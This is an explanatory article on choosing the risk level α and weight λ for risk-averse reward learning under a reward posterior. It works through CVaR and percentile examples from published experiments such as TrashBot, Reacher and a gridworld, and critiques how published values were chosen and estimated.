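# Choosing and adjusting the risk level when an AI system is uncertain about its reward function

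## What is being chosen when someone sets a risk level?

Reward learning methods let an AI system infer what people want from their behaviour instead of relying on a hand-written objective. The inference is rarely conclusive, so the system has to act while many candidate objectives may still fit the evidence. It can act on the average of the candidates, or it can look for behaviour that would turn out acceptably even if one of the less favourable candidates were true. The second approach needs a number, called the risk level, that sets how far into the unfavourable candidates to look. Somebody has to choose the risk level, because the evidence about what people want does not determine it.

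Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, describe a domestic robot that is vacuuming a floor and comes to a pattern it has never encountered. If it learned the task from a few demonstrations, none of which went near such a pattern, it cannot tell from them whether crossing the surface is harmless or would do damage. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give a starker example, in which an engineer prepares a robot for grass and dirt paths and it meets lava after deployment. Her tests cannot distinguish an objective that penalises lava from one that ignores it, because both would have produced the same behaviour everywhere she tested the robot.

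### From feedback to a distribution of returns

A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A reward function attaches a number to situations and actions, and the return of a policy is the sum of the rewards that it collects, usually with later rewards discounted. In what follows, a reward hypothesis is one candidate for the true reward function, and the reward posterior is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to the hypotheses after it has seen the human feedback. Bayes' theorem supplies them:

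P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

Here R is a reward hypothesis, D is the feedback, and P(R) is the probability of the hypothesis before the feedback is seen. Computing P(D | R) requires a model of how people behave when R is what they want. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard model, in which the demonstrator picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q). Q is the return still attainable after that action, and β expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks the better actions. The paper gives two reasons why the posterior stays spread out. A limited set of demonstrations leaves gaps, which more data could fill. Several reward functions can also explain the same behaviour equally well, however many demonstrations are collected.

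Besides demonstrations, the evidence may include comparisons between pairs of trajectories, or a reward function that a designer wrote down and that the system treats as a clue. The posterior usually has no neat formula, so software draws a finite set of samples from it. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 in their experiments, so each sample counted for 1/2,000 of the probability.

A policy can earn different returns under different hypotheses about the reward function, so a policy and a reward posterior together give a distribution of returns. The risk level is applied to that distribution. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot navigates to a goal on a map with grey patches, which might be grass that hides mud or holes. The robot starts with five hypotheses about the reward for entering the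 grey: +50 with probability 0.4, +40 with 0.3, 0 with 0.2, −40 with 0.05 and −500 with 0.05. The mean is +5, so crossing is worthwhile on average. A policy that avoids the grey patches earns the same return under all five hypotheses.

### The percentile criterion and CVaR

Let X be the return of a policy under a hypothesis drawn from the posterior, and let α be the risk level, a number from 0 to 1. The percentile criterion, which finance calls value at risk or VaR, is the return that the policy reaches or exceeds with posterior probability α:

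VaR_α[X] = the largest x for which P(X ≥ x) ≥ α

Conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the average return over the worst 1 − α of the posterior. The share 1 − α is the tail fraction. For a continuous distribution the definition is short:

CVaR_α[X] = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α[X]]

This example counts the amount for the grey patch once per crossing, whereas in the experiment it accrues at every step in the grey. The two criteria then give the following results.

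| Risk level α | Tail fraction | Percentile criterion | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | +40 | −38 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0 | −135 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0 | −270 |
| 0.95 | 5% | −40 | −500 |
| 0.99 | 1% | −500 | −500 |

At α = 0.9 the percentile criterion values the crossing at 0, and would do so even if the worst hypothesis were −5 million instead of −500, because values beyond the percentile don't affect it. CVaR does depend on the size of that loss. It is also easier to optimise. A linear program can solve the CVaR problem, whereas the percentile problem is NP-hard, according to a proof by Delage and Mannor that Brown and colleagues cite. With a small set of hypotheses, raising α further doesn't change CVaR once the tail is no larger than the probability of the worst hypothesis, as the last two rows of the table show.

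The short definition of CVaR fails for a posterior that consists of samples. At α = 0.95 the percentile return is −40, and the average of all returns at or below −40 is −270. But those returns make up 10% of the posterior. The worst 5% is the −500 alone. A formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev gives the right answer in both cases:

CVaR_α[X] = max over s of [ s − E[(s − X)₊] / (1 − α) ]

The notation (s − X)₊ means the shortfall of X below s, or zero if there is none. Evaluating the bracket at a threshold s means averaging the shortfalls over the whole posterior, dividing by the tail fraction and subtracting the result from s. If the distribution is continuous and s is the percentile return, the quotient is the average shortfall within the tail, so the bracket equals the tail's average return. No other threshold gives a higher value, so the maximum over s is also the tail's average return.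 With N samples, the bracket is piecewise linear in s with corners at the sampled returns, so Javed and colleagues find the maximum by trying each of those N values. For the grey patch at α = 0.95, s = −40 gives −40 − (0.05 × 460)/0.05 = −500 and s = 0 gives −540. The maximum is −500, which is the average return in the worst 5% of the posterior.

The formula comes from portfolio management. *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) used it to calculate VaR and optimise CVaR in one procedure. Their follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), deals with the distributions that arise from scenarios and finite sampling, a class that includes sampled reward posteriors.

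Which hypotheses fall in the tail depends on the policy as well as the posterior. For a robot that crosses the patch, the worst hypotheses are those in which the patch is harmful. For one that takes a long detour, they may be those in which each additional step carries a large penalty.

### The risk weight

Few designers want an agent that attends to the tail and nothing else. Brown and colleagues mention an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their objective therefore mixes the two quantities by means of a risk weight λ between 0 and 1:

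λ · E[X] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[X]

At λ = 1 the objective has no tail term, so the agent plans for the mean of the reward posterior. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) points out that this disregards uncertainty about the reward. At λ = 0 only the tail counts, and α determines how pessimistic the agent is. With α close to 1, it plans for nearly the worst hypothesis in its set, but with α = 0 the tail is the entire posterior and CVaR is again the mean. A value of λ or α therefore means little without the other.

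The update rule that Javed and colleagues derive for training a policy shows the joint effect of α and λ. It weights each hypothesis by its probability times a multiplier, which is λ outside the tail and λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) inside it. With α = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, which looks like a mild setting, the multipliers are 0.8 and 4.8. A loss under a hypothesis in the tail then counts six times as much as an equally probable loss outside it, and 5% of the posterior receives 24% of the total weight.

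Someone who sets the risk level is choosing this rate of exchange. The probability of harm is a separate matter, which the posterior already expresses. Brown and colleagues compare the vacuuming robot with an autonomous car that detects a novel object in the road. Even if both systems had the same posterior over "harmless" and "harmful", there would be good reason to make the car more cautious, because its mistake could do much more harm.

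Someone setting a risk level also chooses what X measures. Besides the plain return, Brown and colleagues use "baseline regret", which is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward hypothesis. Despite the name, higher is better. With this measure, the tail contains the hypotheses under which the agent does worst relative to the demonstrator.

### Uncertainty about the reward, and chance in the environment

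Most of the literature on CVaR in sequential decisions concerns a source of bad outcomes other than uncertainty about the reward. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses the example of an automated taxi to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. At the start of the day, the taxi's navigation system doesn't know which roads are congested, but it can learn this by driving around. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. Traffic lights and pedestrians also cause delays, but these stay random however long the taxi drives. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. Uncertainty about the reward is also epistemic, but the missing knowledge is about what people want rather than how the world behaves.

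A risk level that covers only chance outcomes does not protect an agent against uncertainty about the probabilities or rewards themselves. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a small driving task. A short route passes through three hazardous cells and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, while a longer route is safe. One agent minimises tail risk using a point estimate of the crash probability. As long as the data contain no crash, that estimate is zero, so the agent computes a distribution of outcomes with no bad tail and drives into the hazard. Making the agent more risk-averse would not help, because the distribution contains no crashes. A second agent, which plans against every crash probability that is plausible given the data, never crashed. The unknown in this task is a probability rather than a reward, but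 the same problem arises when an agent commits to one reward function, because CVaR taken over chance events does not account for the reward functions the agent has rejected.

Javed and colleagues tested methods with an uncertain reward. Their simulated robot had to learn from three pairwise preferences that it should collect trash and keep out of a grey border. The method that took CVaR over the reward posterior collected 8.4 pieces per episode on average. RAIL, an imitation method that takes CVaR over trajectories under a single learned reward, collected 1.1. The gap between the two methods overstates the effect of how they treat risk, because they also differ in other ways, RAIL received only the better demonstration of each pair, and the 8.4 is the result for the best λ. GAIL, which is RAIL without the risk measure, is a more informative comparison. It collected 2.2, so adding caution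 about chance outcomes did not visibly make up for not knowing the goal.

A risk measure over beliefs can also leave out the risk that comes from chance. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines CVaR over beliefs about the decision problem and uses the expected return within each candidate problem, so chance is averaged out before CVaR is computed. Brown and colleagues do the same with reward hypotheses. Two policies with the same expected return under every hypothesis therefore get the same score, even if one's returns vary much more from run to run.

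A risk level can cover both limited knowledge and chance. Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return, so one number covers both. They prove that this amounts to planning against an adversary who can use a single budget to make bad models of the world more likely, bad luck within a model more likely, or both. Löhr and colleagues use separate parameters for the two. With either approach, a 5% tail means something different from 5% of a reward posterior, and a value that worked well for traffic lights is not evidence of how cautious to be about an unfamiliar floor.

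### Two opposite meanings of α

Depending on the paper, α = 0.95 can denote strong caution or almost none. Brown and colleagues, Javed and colleagues and *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) average over the worst 1 − α of outcomes, so a higher α is more cautious. Rigter and colleagues, *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* and *RACER* (2024) average over the worst α, so a lower α is more cautious. Löhr and colleagues call the tail fraction τ and use α for the cut-off that decides which probability distributions count as plausible. Some authors work with losses, in which case the bad tail is the upper one.

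From here on, α has the meaning Brown and colleagues give it. The criterion is based on the worst 1 − α of the reward posterior, so a higher α is more cautious. Values from papers that use the opposite convention are converted, so 0.05 in Rigter and colleagues' notation becomes 0.95.

### Who or what settles the number

There are four ways to set the risk level. A designer can fix α and λ before deployment, by convention or by experiment. The designer can also compute the best policy for many values and plot the results, which traces the frontier, the set of policies for which neither expected return nor tail performance can improve without worsening the other. This lets the designer compare outcomes rather than abstract parameters. A third option is to leave the decision to an operator, the person or body that sets the risk level for the deployed system and may know more about the stakes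 in that setting. Finally, caution can adapt as human feedback accumulates, either because the posterior narrows while α stays fixed or because a rule changes α.

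## How does the risk level change what the agent does?

A risk level changes an agent's behaviour only if it changes which available policy scores highest. The grey patch in Javed and colleagues' navigation task illustrates this if the robot has another route to the goal. As before, crossing the patch adds −500, −40, 0, +40 or +50 to the return, with probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. (The paper's equation puts a minus sign in front of this amount, but crossing is favourable on average, as the paper states, only without the sign.) Suppose the robot can also take a detour that lowers the return by 100 under every hypothesis, a figure invented for this example.

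### Crossing the patch or going round it

An agent that plans for the mean crosses, because crossing is worth +5 on average and not crossing is worth −100. An agent that considers only the tail compares −100 with the CVaR of crossing, which is −135 at α = 0.8, −270 at α = 0.9 and −500 at α = 0.95, as in the earlier table. All three values are worse than −100, so this agent does not cross.

For any tail fraction 1 − α between 10% and 30%, the two losses contribute 0.05 × −500 + 0.05 × −40 = −27 and the rest of the tail contributes 0, so the CVaR of crossing is −27/(1 − α). This equals the detour's return of −100 when the tail fraction is 27%. The agent therefore crosses when α is below 0.73 and takes the detour when α is above it.

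The percentile criterion switches to the detour at a much higher α. Crossing earns at least −40 with probability 0.95, which is better than the detour's −100, so the agent still crosses at α = 0.95. Just above 0.95, the percentile return for crossing drops to −500 and the agent takes the detour. Between 0.73 and 0.95, the two criteria recommend opposite routes at the same α.

With the combined objective, the agent crosses if λ · 5 + (1 − λ) · CVaR is greater than −100. This requires λ above 0.79 at α = 0.95 and above 0.62 at α = 0.9. The table gives the threshold for λ when the detour has a penalty of 100, and when the penalty is smaller or larger.

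| Risk level α | Detour costs 20 | Detour costs 100 | Detour costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.42 | crosses at any λ | crosses at any λ |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.25 | crosses at any λ |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.62 | crosses at any λ |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

Most changes to the settings have no effect here. With the detour at 100, raising α from 0.95 to 0.99 does not change what the robot does, and neither does raising λ from 0 to 0.75 with α at 0.95. But raising λ from 0.79 to 0.80 increases the score for crossing the patch from −101 to −96, so the robot goes straight across. Behaviour changes at thresholds, and a designer can't tell from the values of α and λ how close a threshold is.

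The thresholds also vary by situation, even for the same agent. At α = 0.9 and λ = 0.7, the robot takes a detour with a penalty of 20 but refuses one with a penalty of 100. A robot that encounters many patches will go round some and cross others, so its average behaviour can change more gradually with α or λ than any single decision does.

### Behaviour between the two extremes

The threshold can remain even when the agent has a continuous choice. In another task from Javed and colleagues, a cart on a track earns a reward equal to its position multiplied by an unknown number b, which has seven possible values from −1 to 0.2. Positions to the left of the centre are negative, so the left side is better on average but worse if b is positive. If the cart can simply stay at a distance d to the left, and the seven values are equally probable, it earns 0.4d per step on average and −0.2d under the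 worst hypothesis. At their setting of α = 0.95, the score is (0.6λ − 0.2) · d. This rises with d if λ is above one third and falls if λ is below it, so the best position is either the far left or the centre, rather than anywhere between.

The agent avoids only part of the risk when doing so sacrifices little reward but avoiding all of it would sacrifice a lot. In the navigation experiment, where the robot receives the grey reward at every step it spends in the grey area, Javed and colleagues set α to 0.96 and varied λ. At high values of λ, the robot cut straight through the grey area. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the area, and at low values it took a longer path that stayed almost entirely outside. At λ = 0.45 each grey step scores −273, but every step also carries a penalty that grows with the square of the robot's distance from the goal, so avoiding part of the grey area can be worthwhile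 even when going all the way round is not.

The measure of tail risk also affects what the agent does. Javed and colleagues repeated the task with the entropic risk measure, which gives bad hypotheses exponentially more weight instead of cutting the posterior off at a percentile. The robot then passed through the edge of the grey area at λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, whereas it had stayed out with CVaR.

Caution can also produce random choices. Suppose there are two equally probable hypotheses and two routes, and each route loses 100 under a different hypothesis and nothing under the other. Either route has a worst case of −100, but tossing a coin between them gives an expected −50 under both hypotheses, so an agent that considers only the worst hypothesis prefers the coin toss. In the machine-replacement problem of Brown and colleagues, the cautious policy repairs machines in some states only with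 a certain probability. Randomising gains nothing at the grey patch, because the detour loses the same amount under every hypothesis and so can't offset a loss on the other route. The coin toss helps only on average over many runs, since on any single run the agent takes one route and bears its whole risk.

### What α and λ do when returns are normally distributed

The grey patch has an irregular distribution, so its thresholds have to be worked out case by case. The formulas are simpler for a normal distribution. Brown and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation. Under that assumption, if the posterior over the weights is normal, the return of every policy is normal too, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that depend on the policy.

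Let z be the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability α. The return exceeds μ − zσ with probability α, so

VaR_α = μ − z · σ

For CVaR, let φ be the standard normal density. The derivative of φ(u) is −u · φ(u), so the integral of u · φ(u) over everything below −z is −φ(z). Dividing by the probability of the tail, 1 − α, gives the tail average of a standard normal variable. Stretching it by σ and shifting it by μ gives

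CVaR_α = μ − σ · φ(z)/(1 − α)

Both criteria subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. They differ only in the multiple, so CVaR at α = 0.95 is the same criterion as the percentile at α = 0.98.

Inserting the CVaR formula into the combined objective leaves

μ − k · σ, with k = (1 − λ) · φ(z)/(1 − α)

Here k is a penalty weight. The agent multiplies a measure of uncertainty by k and subtracts the result from the mean. The parameters α and λ affect the choice of policy only through k, so one of them is redundant. For example, α = 0.99 with λ = 0.23 gives k = 2.06, the same as α = 0.95 with λ = 0. Two designers who reported these settings could have built agents that behave identically, even though one designer would seem far more concerned with extreme cases.

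| Risk level α | Multiplier for the percentile, z | Multiplier for CVaR, φ(z)/(1 − α) | λ that gives k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 2.06 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.62 |

In this setting, α only determines the largest k that varying λ can produce. Testing a grid of values for both parameters would mean training many copies of the same agent. It is simpler to vary k, which is the amount of mean return the agent will give up to reduce the standard deviation σ by one unit. If feedback reduces σ, the penalty shrinks even though k stays the same.

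### When the normal formulas fail

The redundancy holds whenever the returns of all policies are shifted and stretched copies of one distribution, even if that distribution is not normal, though the multiplier will then be different. Posteriors that are skewed or have two peaks generally break this condition, because the shape of the return distribution then varies with the policy.

Suppose one policy loses 30 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains 3.33, while a second gains 30 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 3.33. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so an agent that scores policies by μ − kσ is indifferent between them at any k. At α = 0.95, the CVaR is −30 for the first policy and −3.33 for the second. The CVaR formula for normally distributed returns gives −20.6 for both.

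At the grey patch, the return from crossing has a standard deviation of 118. The normal formula gives a CVaR of −161 at α = 0.8, where the true value is −135, and −239 at α = 0.95, where the true value is −500. The formula is therefore too pessimistic at α = 0.8 and far too optimistic at α = 0.95. An agent that relied on it would switch to the detour at α = 0.55 instead of 0.73. The two settings that were equivalent under normality can also lead to different choices here. If the detour has a return of −450, an agent with α = 0.95 and λ = 0 takes it, but one with α = 0.99 and λ = 0.23 crosses, because the favourable mean has a 23% weight in its score.

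The uncertainty that motivates this research could plausibly produce a posterior with two peaks. For example, an unfamiliar surface is either harmless or damaging, and inconclusive feedback leaves probability on both possibilities. The vacuuming robot and the robot that meets lava both face this kind of uncertainty.

Researchers sometimes assume normality for speed. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained simulated cars to turn across traffic and to merge onto a highway, using CVaR to deal with chance in the traffic. Training needs a CVaR value for every state and action at every update, which would be too expensive to obtain by sampling, so they model the return as normal and use the closed formula. (As printed, their equation evaluates the normal density at the tail fraction itself instead of at the quantile. Taken literally, it would give a multiplier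 of 0.77 for a 5% tail, where the correct value is 2.06.)

The cars became more careful as the tail fraction fell, with fewer collisions and longer waits. But the rewards in this task are far from normally distributed, because a collision earns −50 and a completed manoeuvre earns between 10 and 60. If a manoeuvre ended in a collision 2% of the time and otherwise earned 40, its CVaR at α = 0.99 would be −50, but the normal formula would give about +5. Despite such an error, the settings can still be in the correct order from bold to careful, but the number attached to each one is no longer meaningful.

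### Which versions of the problem a computer can solve

The shape of the posterior also determines whether a computer can find the best policy efficiently. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) found that, for agents that act over many steps, the percentile criterion can be optimised efficiently under some forms of parameter uncertainty but is highly intractable under others. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the problem with uncertain rewards is NP-hard for general reward distributions, but for a normal distribution it becomes a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves efficiently.

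With a posterior of 2,000 equally probable samples and α = 0.95, the percentile criterion ignores how badly a policy does under its worst 100 samples. The solver therefore has to choose which 100 to ignore, and the enormous number of possible choices gives some intuition for why this case is hard. CVaR avoids this difficulty because it still counts losses in the tail.

Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, write out the program for the normal case. They describe a policy by a vector x, which records how much discounted time it spends in each situation taking each action. If m is the vector of mean rewards and Σ their covariance matrix, the task is to maximise

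m · x − z · √(xᵀΣx)

subject to linear constraints that make x achievable. This is the formula μ − zσ again, with μ and σ expressed in terms of the policy. For α of at least 0.5, z is not negative, and the objective has no local maxima in which a solver could get stuck. Replacing z with k turns it into the combined objective, so the same software handles that too. At lower α the sign of z flips and the criterion rewards uncertainty, which destroys this convenient structure. Ruan and colleagues caution that the program needs the exact reward distribution as input and does not hold for distributions in general.

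They nevertheless prefer the percentile to CVaR because it can be estimated more reliably from samples. In a small test, a decision-maker saw 1,000 sampled rewards for each of two actions, one of which was better by a fixed margin, and chose by the estimated percentile or the estimated CVaR at α = 0.9. When the rewards had heavy tails, the percentile led to the correct choice markedly more often. CVaR depends on the size of the most extreme samples, and there are few of those. With 2,000 posterior samples and α = 0.99, it is an average of 20 numbers, so a fresh set of samples could move an agent across a threshold without any change in the feedback. This is a reason to draw more samples or lower α. It does not justify using the percentile where the size of a rare loss matters, because the percentile is stable only because it ignores that size.

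### The same α applied to absolute return and to baseline regret

Even with a fixed posterior, what the agent does depends on what the designer chooses to measure, as well as on α and λ. Brown and colleagues show this in a grid world with white and red cells, where the penalty for each colour is unknown and the exit is in the bottom right corner. The agent sees one demonstration, which keeps to white cells and leaves through the exit. The demonstration suggests that white is preferable to red, but it doesn't show what to do in the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red. The researchers drew 2,000 reward hypotheses from the posterior and computed policies at α = 0.95.

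At λ = 0, the most cautious setting, the policy based on absolute return takes a shortcut through a red cell, while the policy based on baseline regret (the agent's return minus the demonstrator's) avoids red completely. As λ rises, the baseline regret policy starts taking shortcuts too. At λ = 1 the two measures must give the same policy, because subtracting the demonstrator's mean return shifts every policy's score by the same amount.

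A simplified version with invented numbers shows why they disagree at λ = 0. In it, two hypotheses are equally probable. Under the first, the penalty is 6 for crossing a white cell and 8 for crossing a red one. Under the second, the penalties are 1 for white and 10 for red. The shortcut crosses one white cell and one red cell. The long way and the demonstrator's path each cross five white cells.

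| | Both colours expensive | Only red expensive | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, absolute return | −14 | −11 | −14 |
| Long way, absolute return | −30 | −5 | −30 |
| Shortcut, baseline regret | +16 | −6 | −6 |
| Long way, baseline regret | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under absolute return, the agent guards against the hypothesis that every step carries a large penalty, so it leaves quickly, even across red. Under baseline regret, that hypothesis poses no threat, because the demonstrator incurred the same large penalty on white cells. The agent instead guards against the hypothesis that red is much worse than white, which would make the shortcut do worse than the demonstrator did. In this small example, no combination of α and λ makes the agent take the long way under absolute return. Under baseline regret with α at 0.5 or above, it takes the long way whenever λ is below 0.55.

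This holds more generally for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If w is the vector of weights, and f and f_E count how often the agent and the demonstrator encounter each feature, baseline regret is w · (f − f_E). As Javed and colleagues point out, a feature that both encounter equally often drops out of this expression, no matter how uncertain its weight is. The agent takes on risk only when it departs from the demonstrator's behaviour. It can still improve on the demonstrator, because a departure carries little risk if the posterior has little uncertainty about the weights of the features involved.

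When Brown and colleagues compared sampled returns, the absolute-return policy had the flatter distribution across the posterior. The baseline-regret policy followed the demonstrator's returns more closely and had the better tail when performance was measured relative to the demonstrator. They also tested LPAL, an older method that measures performance relative to the demonstrator but plans against an adversarial reward function regardless of its probability. LPAL also avoided red, but it tried to match the demonstrator's feature counts exactly, which made its policy so random that it did not always reach the exit quickly.

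An agent at the same risk level can follow a demonstration exactly or depart from it, depending on how reliable the designer assumes the demonstrator to be. In one cell, the cautious absolute-return policy chose a different action from the one demonstrated. Brown and colleagues attribute this to setting β = 10, which allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. With a large β, the policy matched every demonstrated action.

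Neither measure is always the more cautious one. Baseline regret protects against doing worse than a person would have done, which is sensible if that person was competent, but it does not count the risks that the demonstrator also took. If the demonstrator had crossed the grey patch and the posterior were unchanged, crossing would have a baseline regret of 0 under every hypothesis. (In practice, such a demonstration would also be evidence that the patch is harmless.) The detour would have a mean of −105 and a CVaR of −150 at α = 0.95, because under the most probable hypothesis the agent would miss a gain of 50 and also lose 100 by taking the detour. The agent would then cross at every α and every λ, even though crossing would still carry a 5% chance of −500.

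## What fixed values do designers use, and how do they arrive at them?

Researchers usually fix the risk level of a published reward-learning agent before training. By convention, they set α between 0.9 and 1. Brown and colleagues call this range typical of risk-sensitive applications, and their own values fall within it, as do those of Javed and colleagues. λ has no conventional range, and the values behind Javed and colleagues' main results run from 0.15 to 0.8.

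### Values in published experiments

Brown and colleagues set α to 0.99 for the machine-replacement problem and 0.95 for the grid of white and red cells, and sampled 2,000 reward hypotheses for each. They don't explain the difference, but a higher α suits the machine problem because the cost of leaving a machine unrepaired has a low mean and a long tail that grows as the machine ages. At λ = 1 the agent never repairs anything, so the tail is the only reason to repair. For both tasks, they computed policies for a range of λ values but did not recommend a value.

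Javed and colleagues set α between 0.9 and 0.96. They report results at a single λ for each of the three tasks in which the agent learned its reward from a few comparisons between demonstrations.

| Task | Comparisons | Training runs | α | λ | Cautious agent | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | 3 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 8.4 pieces of trash | 1.1 to 3.4 |
| Reacher | 5 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.7 steps in the uncertain region | 2.1 to 28.4 |
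| Atari Boxing | 3 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.3 | game score of 23.9 | −15.0 to 1.7 |

The reward hypotheses for TrashBot, the trash-collecting robot described earlier, put weights on three features: being in the grey border, being in the white interior and picking up trash. Time in the white interior correlated with the demonstrators' preferences but did not cause them, so the three comparisons were easy to misread. Behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions, did best among the other methods, collecting 3.4 pieces of trash. An agent that planned for the single most likely reward function collected 2.6, and Bayesian REX, which plans for the posterior mean, collected 1.6. GAIL collected only 3.3 pieces, even after 82 times as many steps in the environment.

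In the Reacher task, a two-joint arm has to touch a target. None of the demonstrations entered a red region that sometimes lay between the arm and the target in the test environments. The sampled weights for this region ranged from −1 to +1 with a positive mean, so Bayesian REX spent an average of 13.5 steps there, compared with 1.7 for the cautious agent. The two agents spent about the same time at the target, 102 and 94.5 steps, with standard deviations above 60.

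The Boxing score is the number of hits landed minus the number received. The posterior mean reward put a high weight on hitting the opponent and did not account for the risk of being hit at close range. The cautious agent tried to satisfy both the hypotheses that favored landing hits and those that favored avoiding them, and was the only agent to win by a clear margin.

### Picking λ after seeing the result

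Javed and colleagues say they report the best λ for TrashBot and Boxing. For Reacher, they give 0.15 without explaining how they chose it. To find the best λ, they had to count pieces of trash or look up the game score, both of which measure what the person actually wanted. A deployed agent has no access to such a measure. A designer with a reliable measure of the true reward could train on it directly and would have little use for a reward posterior.

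The comparison with other methods also favours the cautious agent, because those methods had no λ to select. This advantage probably doesn't explain a margin as large as 8.4 to 3.4. But 8.4 estimates what the method can achieve with a well-chosen λ, so a designer who has to guess λ should expect less.

The three values also don't support a common default. The objective gives the tail a share of the total weight equal to (1 − λ) + λ(1 − α), which is 24% for TrashBot, 73% for Boxing and 87% for Reacher. Even within TrashBot, the best λ fell from 0.8 to 0.7 when Javed and colleagues replaced CVaR with the entropic risk measure.

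Another weakness of the Reacher result is that, on one of its two measures, fewer steps in the uncertain region count as better, which favours a low λ whatever the region's true reward is. If the region had been beneficial, as the posterior mean suggested, the agent at λ = 0.15 would have passed up reward and still scored well on this measure.

Caution raised average performance in TrashBot, which should not happen when the posterior is accurate. Suppose a researcher repeatedly draws a true reward function from the prior, generates feedback from it, computes the posterior and trains agents at several values of λ. Averaged over many draws, the agent with λ = 1 earns the most, because it maximises expected return under the same probabilities that govern the draws. If a lower λ gives a higher average, then the posterior is misleading, training has failed to find the best policy for λ = 1, or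 the researcher has tested only one true reward function, which happens to reward caution.

In TrashBot, the posterior mean gave roughly equal weight to white ground and to trash, so an agent could collect reward just by staying on white ground. The tail term increased the influence of sampled hypotheses that gave white ground a negative weight, which made staying there unattractive and left trash as the way to earn reward. Caution therefore helped mainly by correcting a misleading average rather than by protecting against a rare disaster. A different set of three comparisons might have skewed the posterior in another direction, and correcting for that could require a λ quite different from 0.8.

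### How the number of samples limits α

If the posterior consists of N equally probable samples, the tail contains N(1 − α) of them. Brown and colleagues had 100 samples in the tail for the grid world and 20 for the machines. Javed and colleagues ran a random walk of 20,000 steps, which visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability, but kept only 20 samples. At α = 0.95, that leaves one sample in the tail, so CVaR is the return under the worst of the 20. If the Reacher and Boxing posteriors also had 20 samples, their tails at α = 0.9 contained two.

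Javed and colleagues gave the agent a prior over reward functions instead of feedback in three other tasks. In those tasks, α was already high enough that raising it further would not have changed the CVaR. The table lists the lowest α that would have given the same CVaR in each task.

| Task | Reward hypotheses | α used | Contents of the tail | Lowest equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (the cart on a track) | 7, equally probable | 0.95 | part of the worst hypothesis | 0.86 |
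| Navigation past grey patches | 5, the worst with probability 5% | 0.96 | part of the worst hypothesis | 0.95 |
| Reacher with a given prior | 3, the worst with probability 10% | 0.90 | exactly the worst hypothesis | 0.90 |

In these three tasks and in TrashBot, CVaR is the worst case over the hypotheses in the set, so only λ reduces the pessimism. Both papers nevertheless present CVaR as a less pessimistic alternative to planning for the worst-case reward function.

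Beyond the limit, α no longer affects CVaR, but it can still affect training. The update rule that Javed and colleagues print multiplies the probability of each tail hypothesis by 1/(1 − α), which is correct for a hypothesis that fits entirely inside the tail. In CartPole, the worst hypothesis has a probability of 1/7, so it more than fills the 0.05 tail at α = 0.95. Its weight should be 1, but the rule makes it (1/7)/0.05 = 2.86. As printed, the rule therefore makes a λ of 0.5 act like 0.26. In the simplified CartPole task discussed above, the cart should move left once λ exceeds 0.33, but under the printed rule it would do so only above 0.59. Counting only the part of the boundary hypothesis's probability that lies inside the tail corrects the error.

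Useful values of α also have a lower limit. Javed and colleagues found that λ had little or no effect on behaviour when α was 0.8 or less. A wide tail dilutes the harm by mixing harmful hypotheses with harmless ones. At the grey patch, for example, lowering α from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average loss in the tail. The limit depends on how much posterior probability lies on harmful hypotheses. If half of it did, a tail at α = 0.5 would contain only harmful ones. In tasks where the limit is 0.8, a designer with 20 samples can use values from 0.8 to 0.95, which correspond to tails of four samples down to one.

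To have m samples in the tail, a designer needs

N ≥ m / (1 − α)

One sample in the tail is the minimum and gives a poor estimate. If returns are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the true CVaR at α = 0.95 lies 2.06σ below the mean. The worst of 20 samples lies 1.87σ below the mean on average, so the estimate is somewhat optimistic, and its standard error is about 0.5σ. With 20 samples in the tail, the standard error falls to between 0.10σ and 0.15σ for any α from 0.8 to 0.99. This suggests a working rule of N = 20/(1 − α) samples.

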